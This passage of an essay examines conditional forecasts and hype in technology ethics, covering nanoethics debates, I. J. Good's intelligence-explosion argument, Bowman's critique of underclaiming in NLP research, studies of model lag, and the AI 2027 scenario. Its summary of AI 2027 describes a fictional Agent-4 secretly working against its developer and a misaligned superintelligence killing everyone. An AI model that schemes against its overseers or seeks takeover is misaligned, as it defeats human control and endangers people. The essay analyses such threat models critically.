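The philosopher Rebecca Roache answered Nordmann in 2008. The fullest account of her argument outside her own paper is in *Speculative Ethics*, by King, Whitaker and Jones, three bioethicists who mostly disagree with it. She argues that some speculative possibilities would do great harm or great good, and that we should find out which so that we can avoid the harmful ones and pursue the others. This requires ethical judgement, and if ethicists wait until a technology is imminent, scientists will have chosen its direction without them.

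Roache also denies that we should ignore whatever is highly unlikely. When a child is trapped in a cave, we send rescuers even if they will probably find the child dead. King and colleagues reply that if several children are trapped and there are too few rescuers, the team should go first to those it has the best chance of saving. That is a fair description of how ethicists and governments have to divide their time, but it is an argument for setting priorities, not for ignoring unlikely outcomes. King and colleagues take what they call the middle ground. They prefer to address current and imminent problems, but concede that an improbable outcome can deserve attention instead if enough is at stake.

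King and colleagues' best example of foreshortening supports Roache more than they allow. In 1999 Francis Collins, who directed the US National Human Genome Research Institute, described a hypothetical visit to the doctor in 2010. A 23-year-old takes a battery of genetic tests and gets drugs, chosen to suit the results, that lower the risk of heart disease. Collins named ethical and practical obstacles, such as misuse of genetic information and a shortage of trained staff. He left out the scientific "if" of whether genes would predict common diseases well enough to be useful, and in 2010 they mostly did not. Yet the Human Genome Project had spent five percent of its budget on ethical, legal and social questions, and King and colleagues judge that this helped people to write suitable guidelines and laws, even though the timetable was wrong.

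Nordmann and Rip restated the case against speculation more moderately in 2009. They accept that hypothetical cases are part of how ethics works, but they object that speculation displaces other work and that philosophers lend a technology credibility by discussing its most extravagant uses. They also observe that the most visionary promoters are the first to call for ethical debate, which is very close to what critics of AI now call criti-hype.

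Nordmann's remedy had changed too. In 2007 he had said it was not important whether one could tell better scenarios from worse ones. Now he and Rip wrote that ethicists must face the difficulty of knowing which predictions are plausible enough to merit reflection, and they called for discussion of the "quality of promises". They complained that almost nobody had an incentive to check claims about nanotechnology or to hold people to them. This position is better because it requires sorting conditionals by their merits.

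Armin Grunwald, who works on technology assessment at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, criticized their article in detail. Grunwald (2012) points out in *Technikzukünfte als Medium von Zukunftsdebatten und Technikgestaltung* that Nordmann and Rip call most nanoethics too futuristic without giving a threshold or a count. A respectable share of it dealt with the toxicity of nanoparticles and with justice for poor countries. He adds that nobody can tell in advance which worries will prove idle. The argument from opportunity costs also assumes that the total amount of attention is fixed, whereas the speculative topics had increased it by drawing in philosophers of mind and of technology who would otherwise not have worked on nanotechnology.

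Grunwald gives no count of these newcomers either. His point is plausible for philosophers, who choose their own subjects, but less so for a parliamentary committee that has only one afternoon.

Grunwald accepts one of the criticisms. Many statements about nanotechnology depended on two or three uncertain conditions: a consequence might follow from using a product, which somebody might develop if research went in a certain direction. Often the opposite consequence was just as conceivable, with no grounds for preferring either. He concludes that such work can clarify concepts and prepare for later debates but cannot settle what to do. The more speculative the consequences, the less practical guidance one should draw from them. An opinion piece published by the Oxford Martin School proposes much the same rule.

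*Responsibility through Anticipation* (Urueña, 2022) argues that Nordmann wrongly assumes people describe futures to know what is coming. They may also be planning, exploring a range of possibilities, or critically examining other people's visions. Anyone who writes a scenario can use this defence, provided readers can tell which of these the author is doing.

### How a true conditional can mislead

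Strictly speaking, a person who says "if A, then B" is making a claim only about the link between A and B. But the statement can still leave people with a false belief in three ways.

The speaker can make the condition seem likely without saying that it is. A writer who gives the condition one line and describes the consequence for twenty pages will have this effect on most readers, as will one who treats the existence of a debate as evidence for the condition. The speaker can also overstate the link between the two by saying "will" where the evidence supports "might", as in the sentence about the Netherlands. In other cases, the original projection is sound, but someone drops the condition when retelling it. Most of the blame then belongs to that person, although an author who puts the consequence in the title and the condition in a footnote can foresee the omission.

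Some invented numbers show how much the "if" is worth. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a cheap robot able to clean hotel rooms will go on sale within five years. Call this event A. Suppose also that if the robot does go on sale, there is a 60 percent chance that large hotels will halve their cleaning staff, which we can call B. The chance that both things happen is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) = 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

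An analyst who reports that hotels will probably halve their staff if the robot arrives has said something true. A reader who loses the "if" hears 60 percent, five times the right figure for the whole story. (The total chance of B is a little above 12 percent, because hotels could cut staff for other reasons. If the chance of that without the robot is 5 percent, it adds 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, for a total of 16 percent.)

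A story quickly becomes less likely as it adds steps. If it has four successive steps, each with a 70 percent chance of happening given the steps before it, the whole sequence has about a 24 percent chance (0.7⁴). A reader can find every step convincing and forget that the whole sequence will probably not happen. This is a risk with any detailed scenario, such as *AI 2027*.

Critics can also misuse this calculation, because splitting a forecast into ten steps can make almost anything look improbable. They underclaim if the steps depend heavily on one another, since later steps often become much more likely once the first has happened. If the first step has a chance of 0.7 and the other three then have 0.95 each, the total is about 0.60. They also underclaim if other paths lead to the same outcome, because multiplying gives the probability of only one path.

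A conditional projection can be hype, but only if the speaker's wording or emphasis makes the condition seem likelier, or the consequence more certain to follow from it, than the evidence supports. An unlikely condition or a dramatic consequence is not enough to make it hype. If a critic drops the "if" and then ridicules the resulting prediction, the critic, not the speaker, has foreshortened the conditional.

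### Why a small probability can still matter

An outcome with a probability of 12 percent will probably not happen, but it may still be the most important thing to prepare for. If a dam has a 1 percent chance of failing and its failure would kill 10,000 people, the expected loss is 100 lives. A repair that halves the chance of failure saves 50 lives in expectation, which most people would think worth a good deal of money. An engineer can say that the dam will probably hold and that the town should repair it without exaggerating or contradicting herself.

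The reasoning has limits, because a large enough catastrophe can make any probability above zero look decisive. Roache mentioned a lawsuit that tried to stop the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, on the ground that it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. King and colleagues reply that this principle would also rule out chemistry, since a new compound might conceivably start a reaction that destroyed the ozone layer. The dam is different because engineers can inspect it and compare it with other dams, so the 1 percent estimate is based on evidence. The calculation can't guide a decision when nobody can say whether an action makes the disaster more or less likely, which is the situation Grunwald worries about.

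High stakes also don't justify sloppy wording. They can justify discussing a 12 percent risk at length, but not describing it as if it were 60 percent.

### I. J. Good's argument and his forecast

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), the founding text on machines that improve themselves, contains a conditional claim and a dated forecast, and people often accept or reject the two together. The statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good concluded that such a machine could design even better machines. Good wrote that this would "unquestionably" set off an "intelligence explosion", and that people would never have to invent anything again, provided the first machine was docile enough to tell them how to control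 it.

Good forecast that the machine would more likely than not exist by 2000. It did not, which counts against the forecast, though one miss does not prove that his judgement was bad. The miss is not evidence against the conditional claim that such a machine, if built, would lead to an intelligence explosion. It is a mistake to dismiss that claim because the date was wrong, or to think that progress towards the machine proves it.

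The conditional has to be judged by its reasoning, which is much stronger for the first part than for the second. That an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines follows almost directly from the definition, but an explosion does not follow from that. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 points better on some scale, the successor designs one that is 5 points better again, and the next gain is 2.5 points. If the gains keep halving, every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but the total improvement never reaches 20 points. An explosion also requires that the gains don't shrink too fast, which depends on how hard each new improvement is to find and how long it takes to build and test. Good may have been right that an explosion would follow, but "unquestionably" overstates the link.

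Good's proviso about docility is a second "if", and his own forecast leaves it out. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, an essay by the mathematician and novelist who made the idea famous, quotes both statements. The forecast is that the machine will more probably than not be built in the twentieth century "and" be the last invention that people need make. This claim needs more support than a claim about either part alone. If the machine, once built, had a 60 percent chance of being the last invention, the chance of building it by 2000 would have had to exceed 83 percent for the two together to be more probable than not.

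### When cautions protect a company's projection

American securities law specifies how far an attached caution excuses a projection that turns out wrong. Congress adopted the rule in 1995 because it feared that lawsuits were discouraging companies from saying anything about the future. The rule, section 78u–5 of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, is a "safe harbor" for forward-looking statements. These include revenue projections, management's plans, and the assumptions behind them, so the rule covers both the "if" and the "then". The listed statements do not include reports of what a product has already done.

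Investors who sue over such a statement lose if any one of three things is true:

- the company labelled the statement as forward-looking and added "meaningful cautionary statements" identifying important factors that could make the results materially different;
- the statement was immaterial;
- the investors cannot prove that the person who made it, or the executive who made or approved it for the company, actually knew it was false or misleading.

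The statute requires a "meaningful" caution that names particular factors, so a general remark that the future is uncertain should not be enough for a written projection. A company also gets no protection for warning that something might go wrong when it knows that it already has, as the law firm Pillsbury explains in *When Is a Cautionary Statement Not Meaningful*. This is a good rule outside the law too. A developer that knows its system fails a third of the time misleads people by saying that it "may sometimes make errors".

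Lawyers disagree about how much protection a good cautionary statement gives a company. *Cleaning the Murky Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements* argues that it is a complete defence, even where investors allege that the company knew the projection was false. Brinker (2012), in *Adding Meaning to "Meaningful Cautionary Statements"*, wants courts to read "meaningful" narrowly to protect investors. On the first view, a statement can be legally safe and still be hype, because a company can avoid damages without having given its audience an accurate picture.

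Even with cautions, the safe harbor does not cover statements that a company makes in connection with an initial public offering, when it first sells shares to the public, or financial statements prepared under the usual accounting rules. It applies only in private lawsuits, and only to companies that already report to the securities regulator. It also does not require a company to update a projection when circumstances change, although a reader of an old forecast would want to know that its author no longer expected the condition to be met.

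FindLaw's *Securities Litigation* reports that the regulator found companies were not using the rule's new protection to disclose more or better information about the future. One explanation was that courts had not yet said how the rule worked.

### Tests for a conditional projection

The disputes over nanotechnology, Good's machine and company forecasts suggest seven tests that a reader can apply to any "if, then" claim about technology.

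1. *Can anyone observe the condition?* "If we conquer ageing" is too vague. "If a drug adds ten healthy years to the lives of people in a trial" tells everyone what to look for.
2. *Is there evidence for the condition apart from the fact that people are discussing it?* A measured trend counts for something, and more if there is a known reason for it to continue.
3. *If the condition came true, how could the consequence still fail?* An author who has not considered this has probably overstated the link.
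4. *Would the reasons support the opposite consequence equally well?* Longer lives might bankrupt pension funds, or people might retire later and keep them solvent. Until somebody has grounds for choosing, the conditional is a topic for research and not a basis for policy.
5. *What is the probability of the whole story?* Each step needs its probability given the steps before it, and other routes to the same outcome need adding in.
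6. *Does the "if" appear wherever the "then" does?* The title, the summary and the press release matter most, since many people will read nothing else.
7. *Is the action that the author wants worth taking at that overall probability?* Spending five percent of the genome project's budget on ethics was reasonable even if personalised medicine came late. Calling people accomplices to murder for doubting that anyone will cure ageing is unreasonable at any probability.

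## Language researchers who understated what their systems could do

The computer scientist Samuel Bowman (2021), who taught at New York University and later joined Anthropic, argued in *When Combating Hype, Proceed with Caution* that researchers in his own field were understating what their systems could do. The field was natural language processing (NLP), which builds programs that handle human language. Bowman said its researchers were so anxious to avoid feeding the hype that they had developed habits of writing and citing that made the best systems look worse than they were. The founders of AI and the promoters of nanotechnology had made the opposite mistake by promising too much.

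A leading NLP conference published a revised version in May 2022 as *The Dangers of Underclaiming*. Bowman chose the word "underclaiming" for lack of a better one. It suggests modesty about one's own work, but most of the researchers he criticised were understating what other people's systems could do.

These researchers had reason to be wary. From 2017 to 2019, several groups found that programs with excellent benchmark scores failed when someone altered the questions slightly. Bowman accepted these findings and thought they had made the field more careful, but he objected to how people later used them.

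### Old failures cited against new systems

In a test called SQuAD, a program reads a paragraph from Wikipedia and answers a question about it. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang changed such paragraphs by adding a sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. For one paragraph, the question was which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and a program correctly answered "John Elway". Jia and Liang then added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean who wore number 37 in the "Champ Bowl". The program changed its answer to "Jeff Dean", though the added sentences rarely fooled people.

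Researchers were still citing this result years later as evidence about then-current systems. Bowman's main example is an award-winning 2020 paper by the linguist Tal Linzen. It cited Jia and Liang to support the claim that "current deep learning systems" behave unpredictably, and unlike humans, on data that differs from their training data. But Jia and Liang had tested systems that predated pretraining, in which a network first learns from a huge body of ordinary text and then adapts to a particular task. By 2020 almost every leading system used pretraining.

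The table gives the F1 scores that Bowman collected for the best system in the 2017 study and for two later systems. F1 measures, from 0 to 100, how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one.

| Test | ReasoNet (2017) | BERT-Base (2018) | XLNet-Base (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SQuAD | 81 | 87 | 89 |
| Altered, easier set | 50 | 72 | 77 |
| Altered, harder set | 39 | 64 | 69 |

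On the harder set, ReasoNet fell 61 points short of a perfect score and XLNet fell 31 points short, so two years of progress had roughly halved the errors. Bowman knew of no results for any newer system.

The same figures also weaken Bowman's argument slightly. He wrote that there was no reason to expect the failures of current systems to resemble those of 2017 in size or in kind. He was right about the size, but his table suggests that the weakness was still there, since XLNet lost 20 points when someone added misleading sentences, compared with 42 for ReasoNet. In 2020 one could truthfully have written that newer systems had the same problem about half as badly, which is very different from presenting the 2017 result as current.

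A less obvious version of the problem was that researchers kept studying older models, such as BERT, a language model that Google released in autumn 2018. Bowman took a random sample of ten papers that analysed pretrained models at NAACL 2021, a major NLP conference. Five studied only BERT, and the median lag between a model's release and the publication of the analysis was nearly three years. Ten papers are too few for a precise figure, but none of them studied a model released after summer 2019, about two years before the conference. At another conference later in 2021, he found a median lag of two years.

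Bowman acknowledged that careful analysis takes time, and that people often study an older model to reproduce earlier findings. But researchers could have run many of the same analyses on newer models, such as RoBERTa and DeBERTa, with hardly any change to their code. The results might have been very different. In a Winograd schema, a program has to work out what a pronoun refers to, as in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". On one set of these problems, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa got 96 percent right. A paper that accurately described BERT's poor common sense could therefore be quite wrong about what the technology could do.

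Anyone surveying the literature would therefore have read about the newest systems' successes alongside the failures of systems two or three years older. The failures were often so bad that a reader might reasonably have doubted the successes.

### An argument about meaning

In 2020 Emily Bender, who later co-wrote *The AI Con*, and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language, such as text, cannot learn meaning. They took meaning to be the relation between language and something outside it, and reasoned that a program trained only on words has no access to what is outside.

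Bowman found Bender and Koller's argument convincing under some mainstream definitions of meaning, though not all. But he pointed out that it implies little about how a system behaves. Suppose a translation program has built a detailed model of the world from text and consults it for every sentence. By their definition, the program still translates without meaning, however good its translations are. The argument also does not settle the case of models trained on images as well as text.

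Other researchers cited the argument to support much more than it claimed. One paper cited it as evidence that language models do well on tests by exploiting biased patterns in the data, though Bender and Koller had not measured performance. Another cited it as the motivation for a new regularisation technique, a way of constraining what a model learns in training. That makes little sense, because the technique still trained the model on text, and if text alone cannot teach meaning in principle, no adjustment to the training will fix that.

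Bowman blamed the people who cited the paper, but Bender and Koller had encouraged the stronger reading. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded islanders and learns to imitate one of them from the messages alone. When a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to fight it off with sticks, the octopus cannot give a useful answer. This prediction about behaviour does not follow from their definition of meaning. Language models that have learned mostly from text now give sensible answers to questions like this one. One can still say that they do so without meaning, but then one can no longer use the lack of meaning to predict what they will fail at.

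### Tests made from a model's own mistakes

The last kind of underclaiming came from adversarial test sets. To build one, researchers pay people to write questions while a model answers them live, and keep the questions it gets wrong. The resulting test is hard and can help find weaknesses, but the model used to build it scores zero by design, however good that model is.

A test made from the questions one model got wrong can be very misleading. Suppose model A answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly and researchers make a test from the 50 it missed. Model B answers only 900 of the 1,000 correctly, but its mistakes are unrelated to A's. On the new test, A scores 0 percent and B about 90 percent, although A is the better model. A third model that closely resembles A will also score very poorly, whatever its ability.

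A competent person could also score zero on such a test. Careful annotators often disagree about questions of language, so someone could build the test from the items on which that person differed from the majority. Bowman concluded that absolute scores on these sets are meaningless as measures of capability. This is too strong for high scores, because a new model that gets 95 percent on questions earlier models got wrong has clearly stopped making most of those mistakes.

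People quoted the low scores. One 2020 paper cited results on an adversarial test set as showing that language models "do not take into account the presence of negation in sentences". In 2021, Bender and three co-authors relied partly on results from a similar test when they wrote that "no actual language understanding is taking place" in systems built on language models. For that test, researchers had used groups of weak models to filter the questions, which avoids a guaranteed score of zero but can still distort the scores by any amount.

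### Why underclaiming does harm

Bowman gave two main reasons to worry, besides the waste of time on problems that newer systems had already solved.

One risk of understating what language systems could do was that researchers would lose credibility. Companies were using these systems to moderate content and screen job applications, and the systems showed racial and gender biases that nobody knew how to remove reliably. A researcher who wants to stop this may be tempted to emphasise how bad the systems are. But the operator can see whether a system does its job, and is usually not the person it harms. If researchers tell a company that a visibly useful product does not understand language, the company has little reason to believe them when they add, correctly, that it discriminates.

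Bowman's other concern was that governments and researchers cannot prepare for the effects of AI if experts describe the technology as weaker than it is. He expected progress in NLP to cause upheavals in education, medicine and law, and to make mass surveillance and misinformation more effective. He also summarised the arguments that highly capable AI could be catastrophic. He said that none was conclusive, but that even a small risk of a global catastrophe warrants a strong response.

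Bowman expected these changes to take "many years or decades". OpenAI released ChatGPT six months after the conference, and by the next school term teachers were dealing with essays it had written.

The argument about credibility is plausible, but Bowman gave no example of a company that ignored a warning for this reason. When a reader of a draft asked for evidence, he called the omission a missed opportunity and said he hadn't had the time or expertise to look for similar cases in other applied fields. He also told readers of the draft that he had written it to introduce NLP researchers to the arguments about AI risk, but the SQuAD scores and the dates of the NAACL papers don't depend on that purpose.

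### Hype in the same field, and a rule for reporting failures

Bowman called hype real and harmful, and did not think tolerating it was the answer to underclaiming. It was probably worst in company publicity and the media, but researchers produced it too. In 2018 a team at Microsoft announced that its system had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese to English. Bowman thought this severely overstated the result, given what most people would expect of a human-level translator. Other researchers soon showed one problem with the claim when they found that professional translators preferred the human versions if they compared whole documents instead of isolated sentences.

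His basic remedy was to hold negative claims to the standard that reviewers already apply to positive ones. He also proposed a rule of thumb. Anyone who describes a model's failure on a test should make clear:

1. what kind of model failed;
2. whether it is significantly less capable than the current state of the art in that domain;
3. whether someone designed the test to trick that model or one like it.

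Bowman deliberately limited the rule to failures. When a model succeeds at something, developers usually check that the next generation can do it too. Nobody has the same incentive to retest an old failure, so claims about it stay in the literature after they have stopped being true.

Bowman's other suggestions would take more work. He wanted better benchmarks, because researchers who have often seen impressive scores followed by disappointment have good reason to distrust the next one. He wanted software that would automatically run existing analyses on each new model. He also hoped for better forecasts from scaling laws, the measured relationships between a model's performance and its size, data and computing power. At the time, these laws mostly predicted loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which does not translate directly into what the model can do.

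### Whether fear of hype was the cause

Bowman posted the draft on a forum for AI safety researchers, where the most serious objection was about motives. One commenter agreed with his criticisms of particular papers but doubted that the researchers were trying to counter hype. The commenter argued that academics understate existing work in many fields, including ones with no hype, because they want their own method to look better than the previous best and their problem to seem unsolved, and because they copy citations without checking them. One of the papers Bowman criticised had cited the 2017 failures and then presented a new method for fixing them, and researchers who wanted to dampen expectations would be unlikely to announce a breakthrough in the same paper.

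Another example was Delphi, a model for answering ethical questions. Its developers reported that it was 91 percent accurate, while OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 52 percent, about chance. GPT-3 reached about 84 percent when they put a few examples in the prompt, but the abstract did not mention that.

Bowman largely agreed. He said that an earlier draft had given a similar explanation, and that he had chosen the kinder one partly to avoid losing the readers he was criticising. He added that a growing share of NLP papers analysed models without proposing a competing one, so the incentive to make one's own method look good did not explain those papers as well. The first abstract said that researchers played down successes "in an effort to avoid reinforcing widespread hype". The published abstract says only that they often do so in response to hype.

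The commenter made the stronger argument. Bowman showed that papers understated what current systems could do, but he offered no evidence about why. Readers are misled whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on it. If the cause is careless citation and self-promotion, telling researchers to worry less about hype will not help much, but requiring them to name the model and say how it compares with current systems might.

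### Old models in the papers of 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since studied the lag between models and publications. The most ambitious study is *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026). They registered their plan in advance, searched a database of scholarly work for papers on language models dated January 2022 to April 2026, and found 112,303 records. An AI model read the titles and abstracts and kept the 18,574 papers that tested a named model on a task in a field such as medicine, law, coding or education. Two people independently coded a sample to check the model's judgements.

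Gringras and Salahshoor measured how far behind each paper was using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150. They subtracted the score of the best model each paper tested from that of the best model publicly available at the time of the test. The median gap was 10.45 points. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 7.9 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released nine months earlier. The gap between the tested and available models was widening by about 4 points a year.

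The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers do not say when the tests took place. Of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could analyse, 18.4 percent gave a date. For the rest, they assumed the tests took place 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers that gave a usable date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. If undated tests are instead assumed to have taken place on the day of publication, the overall median rises to 14.84. That assumption is unrealistic, but the resulting figure comes closest to how far behind the models were when the paper came out, which is what a reader needs to know.

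Some papers were very far behind. The best model used was GPT-3.5 or older in 810 of the 8,775 papers from 2025 and in 185 of the 3,868 from early 2026. Most of these papers mentioned only "ChatGPT", which Gringras and Salahshoor counted as GPT-3.5, so some may have used a newer version. But 174 papers from 2025 and 33 from 2026 named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3.

Of the abstracts, 52.5 percent stated conclusions about AI or language models in general instead of the model tested, and the practice was becoming more common. Bowman found the same mistake in citations of Jia and Liang, but here researchers were making it about their own results.

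If researchers picked weak models to make AI look bad, papers with negative conclusions should have used models that were further behind than those in papers with positive ones. The estimated difference was 0.29 points in the opposite direction and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Sceptics and enthusiasts both tested old models, which suggests that cost and habit matter more than a wish to make AI look bad. The study cannot show how many conclusions would change if somebody repeated the tests on a newer model.

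Slow peer review explains only part of the delay. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications that evaluated language models. The newest model in each was typically 474 days old when the work appeared. That is shorter than the lag Bowman found in 2021, though the samples are too different for a close comparison. But developers now replace models faster, and 97 percent of the 2026 publications came out after a successor to the model they tested. Among the journal articles whose model had a successor by publication, about four in five were received by the journal after that successor was released.

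In medicine, the most rigorous studies lag furthest behind current models. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, mapped 11,628 records and found that the average lag grew from about 4 months in early 2023 to 18 months in mid-2026. The median randomised trial tested a model that was 21 months old. They blame the choice of model more than slow trials, because 62 percent of the trials tested a discontinued family of models, and the few that tested a family still in development were no further behind than other studies. This reasoning is shaky, because a two-year trial that began with GPT-3.5 when it was new would also count as having tested a discontinued family.

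A study of an old model can still have value. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, distinguishes a model's age from whether a claim based on it still holds. "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%" remains true if it was true then, while "Large language models achieve 68%" can become false with the next release. Findings about how far students trust a chatbot, or how a hospital fits one into its routines, may hold for much longer than findings about what AI cannot do.

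Researchers still leave out much of the information needed to follow Bowman's rule. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, examined 74,029 NLP papers and found that only 14 percent of the mentions of commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave the exact version. A third of the papers that used these models relied on at least one that its developer had since shut down, so nobody can repeat those experiments in full through official channels. Dong and colleagues also warn reviewers not to treat the absence of the newest commercial model as a weakness in itself, since many universities cannot afford it. Bowman's rule does not require anyone to buy it. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that authors would need about two sentences to state the exact version, the scope of the claim and whether the model's reasoning mode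 was on.

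## AI 2027: a scenario accused of hype

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI overtakes people at every mental task by the end of 2027. US Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), while critics dismissed it as science fiction. *AI 2027* gives dates and numbers, so people can now check much of it.

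The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly. His co-authors were the forecaster Eli Lifland, the AI researcher Thomas Larsen, the Harvard student Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the team's material as a story.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Its AI agents are impressive but unreliable in mid-2025. By early 2026 a model called Agent-1 is speeding up the company's own research, and later that year AI starts to take some jobs. Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027. Agent-3, finished in March, is a better programmer than any human, and Agent-4, which follows in September, is a better AI researcher than any human. OpenBrain's safety team then finds signs that Agent-4 is secretly working against the company, and somebody leaks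 the team's memo to the *New York Times*.

At this point the story splits into two endings. In one, the company races on, and a superintelligence that does not share human goals kills everyone. In the other, the company slows down and people stay in control. The story draws on separate research papers about when the key systems might arrive, how fast progress would go after that, and what goals the systems might have. Its writers also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people.

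### AI that speeds up AI research

The scenario depends on AI speeding up the research that improves AI. I. J. Good's 1965 argument left open whether the gains from each new machine would be large and fast enough to cause an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo and colleagues give numerical estimates of the size and speed of these gains.

The main quantity in AI 2027 is a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain, with AI's help, makes as much progress on its algorithms in one week as its staff would make alone in a week and a half. In the scenario, the multiplier rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 3 in January 2027, 10 in June and about 50 in September.

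"AI 2027" does account for bottlenecks. In the scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 in March 2027, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at thirty times human speed. They make research only four times as fast, because someone still has to choose good experiments and the experiments need computing power. This research multiplier also excludes the half of AI progress that comes from bigger computers, so a multiplier of 10 would make total progress only about (10 + 1) ÷ 2 = 5.5 times as fast as usual.

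*AI 2027* estimates how long people alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, then adjusts for how much AI speeds up the work. For example, suppose people would need four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. If AI makes that work ten times as fast, it takes about five months, as it does in the story. If AI only doubles the speed, it takes two years, and the events of late 2027 move to 2029 or later. The scenario's timeline therefore depends heavily on the size of the speed-up, even for someone who accepts everything else in it.

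### Which parts are forecasts

AI 2027 uses a confident present tense throughout, although its authors are much more confident in some parts than in others. Boxes beside the text explain these differences.

AI 2027 forecasts events up to the end of 2026 mostly by extending existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores, and it calls this period "substantially more grounded than what follows". For 2027 it gives a best guess about the speed of progress but says it could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster.

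The dates after March 2027 rest on estimates of how long the later steps would take if a superhuman coder arrived that month. The authors call their account of what goes on inside Agent-3 and Agent-4 "best-guess speculation", and compare predicting the strategy of such systems to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. Of the two endings, the race ending seemed most plausible to them. They wrote the other by asking what would be most likely to leave people in control, and they don't recommend either as a plan.

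In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead wrote that all their forecasts now assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, a government slowing it down. They admitted that they had not been clear about this before. This assumption is reasonable, but it makes the forecasts harder to refute, because a missed date after a government-imposed slowdown would no longer count against them.

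### Why the year in the title caused trouble

The year in the title of AI 2027 was its authors' *mode*, the single year they thought most likely for the arrival of superhuman AI. Their *medians*, the dates by which they thought there was a 50 percent chance of it, were later. Many readers, however, took the title to mean that the authors expected superhuman AI in 2027.

An invented forecast shows how the two can differ.

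| Year of arrival | Chance of arriving in that year | Chance of having arrived by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 18% | 26% |
| 2028 | 14% | 40% |
| 2029 | 11% | 51% |
| 2030 | 9% | 60% |
| 2031 to 2035 | 20% (4% a year) | 80% |
| Later or never | 20% | |

The mode is 2027, which has the highest chance of any year at 18 percent. The median is 2029, when the running total passes 50 percent. This forecaster thinks 2027 is the most likely year, but also that there is a 74 percent chance the event won't have happened by the end of it. Forecasts of new technology often look like this, because the event can't happen before today but could be delayed for decades.

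A story has to be set in some year, and the most likely one is a sensible choice. Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the story's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. Alexander's announcement, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

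Very few people who see a title read the subtitle of a separate blog post. In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the authors added a note to the introduction explaining that 2027 was only their most likely year. By then newspapers and politicians had been discussing the scenario for months.

### The charge that it was fiction

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called AI 2027 "a work of fiction, not a work of science", and Emily Bender called it "Big Tech fan fiction", according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Finds "AI 2027" Forecast Broadly on Track for Capabilities* (2026). Such critics object that the scenario substitutes vivid detail for evidence.

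AI 2027 describes the theft of Agent-2, for example, in great detail. Spies use an insider's credentials to copy the model in less than two hours, in about 25 pieces of 100 gigabytes, each from a different server, slowly enough to avoid a spike in traffic. These details make the theft feel like something that has already happened, but they aren't evidence of whether China will steal such a model. Each added detail also makes the story a little less likely.

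Lifland acknowledged on AXRP that vague claims are more likely to be true, but said that working out specific hypotheses is valuable even when any particular one is unlikely. The detail about the theft, for example, is useful because a company's security staff can check whether they would detect such a transfer from their own servers.

Bender's phrase also suggests that the story serves the technology companies. *AI 2027* did take the companies' ambitions seriously. Its introduction mentioned that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all expected human-level AI within five years, and said that dismissing this as just hype would be "a grave mistake". But it is unlikely to have been meant as advertising, because the same writers' next big publication, *AI 2040*, called for delaying superintelligence until 2040. A warning can still advertise a product by accident, as critics of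 criti-hype argue, and a reader of *AI 2027* might well conclude that OpenAI's shares were a good investment.

The better version of the complaint is that the research papers, computer code and graphs that came with Alexander's story made it look like a scientific result. If the calculations were weak, readers trusted the story more than they should have.

### A curve that reaches infinity

In mid-2025 a computational physicist published a very long critique of the code that AI 2027 used to estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive. Its most serious objection was to the shape of one curve.

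That part of the model used the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80 percent success and calculated when the horizon would be long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years of work. The forecasters gave about 40 percent of the weight to a curve on which the horizon doubles at regular intervals, and about 40 percent to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

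On the superexponential curve the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. The time needed for *n* doublings is

t = 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9<sup>2</sup> + … + 0.9<sup>n−1</sup>) = 45 × (1 − 0.9<sup>n</sup>) months.

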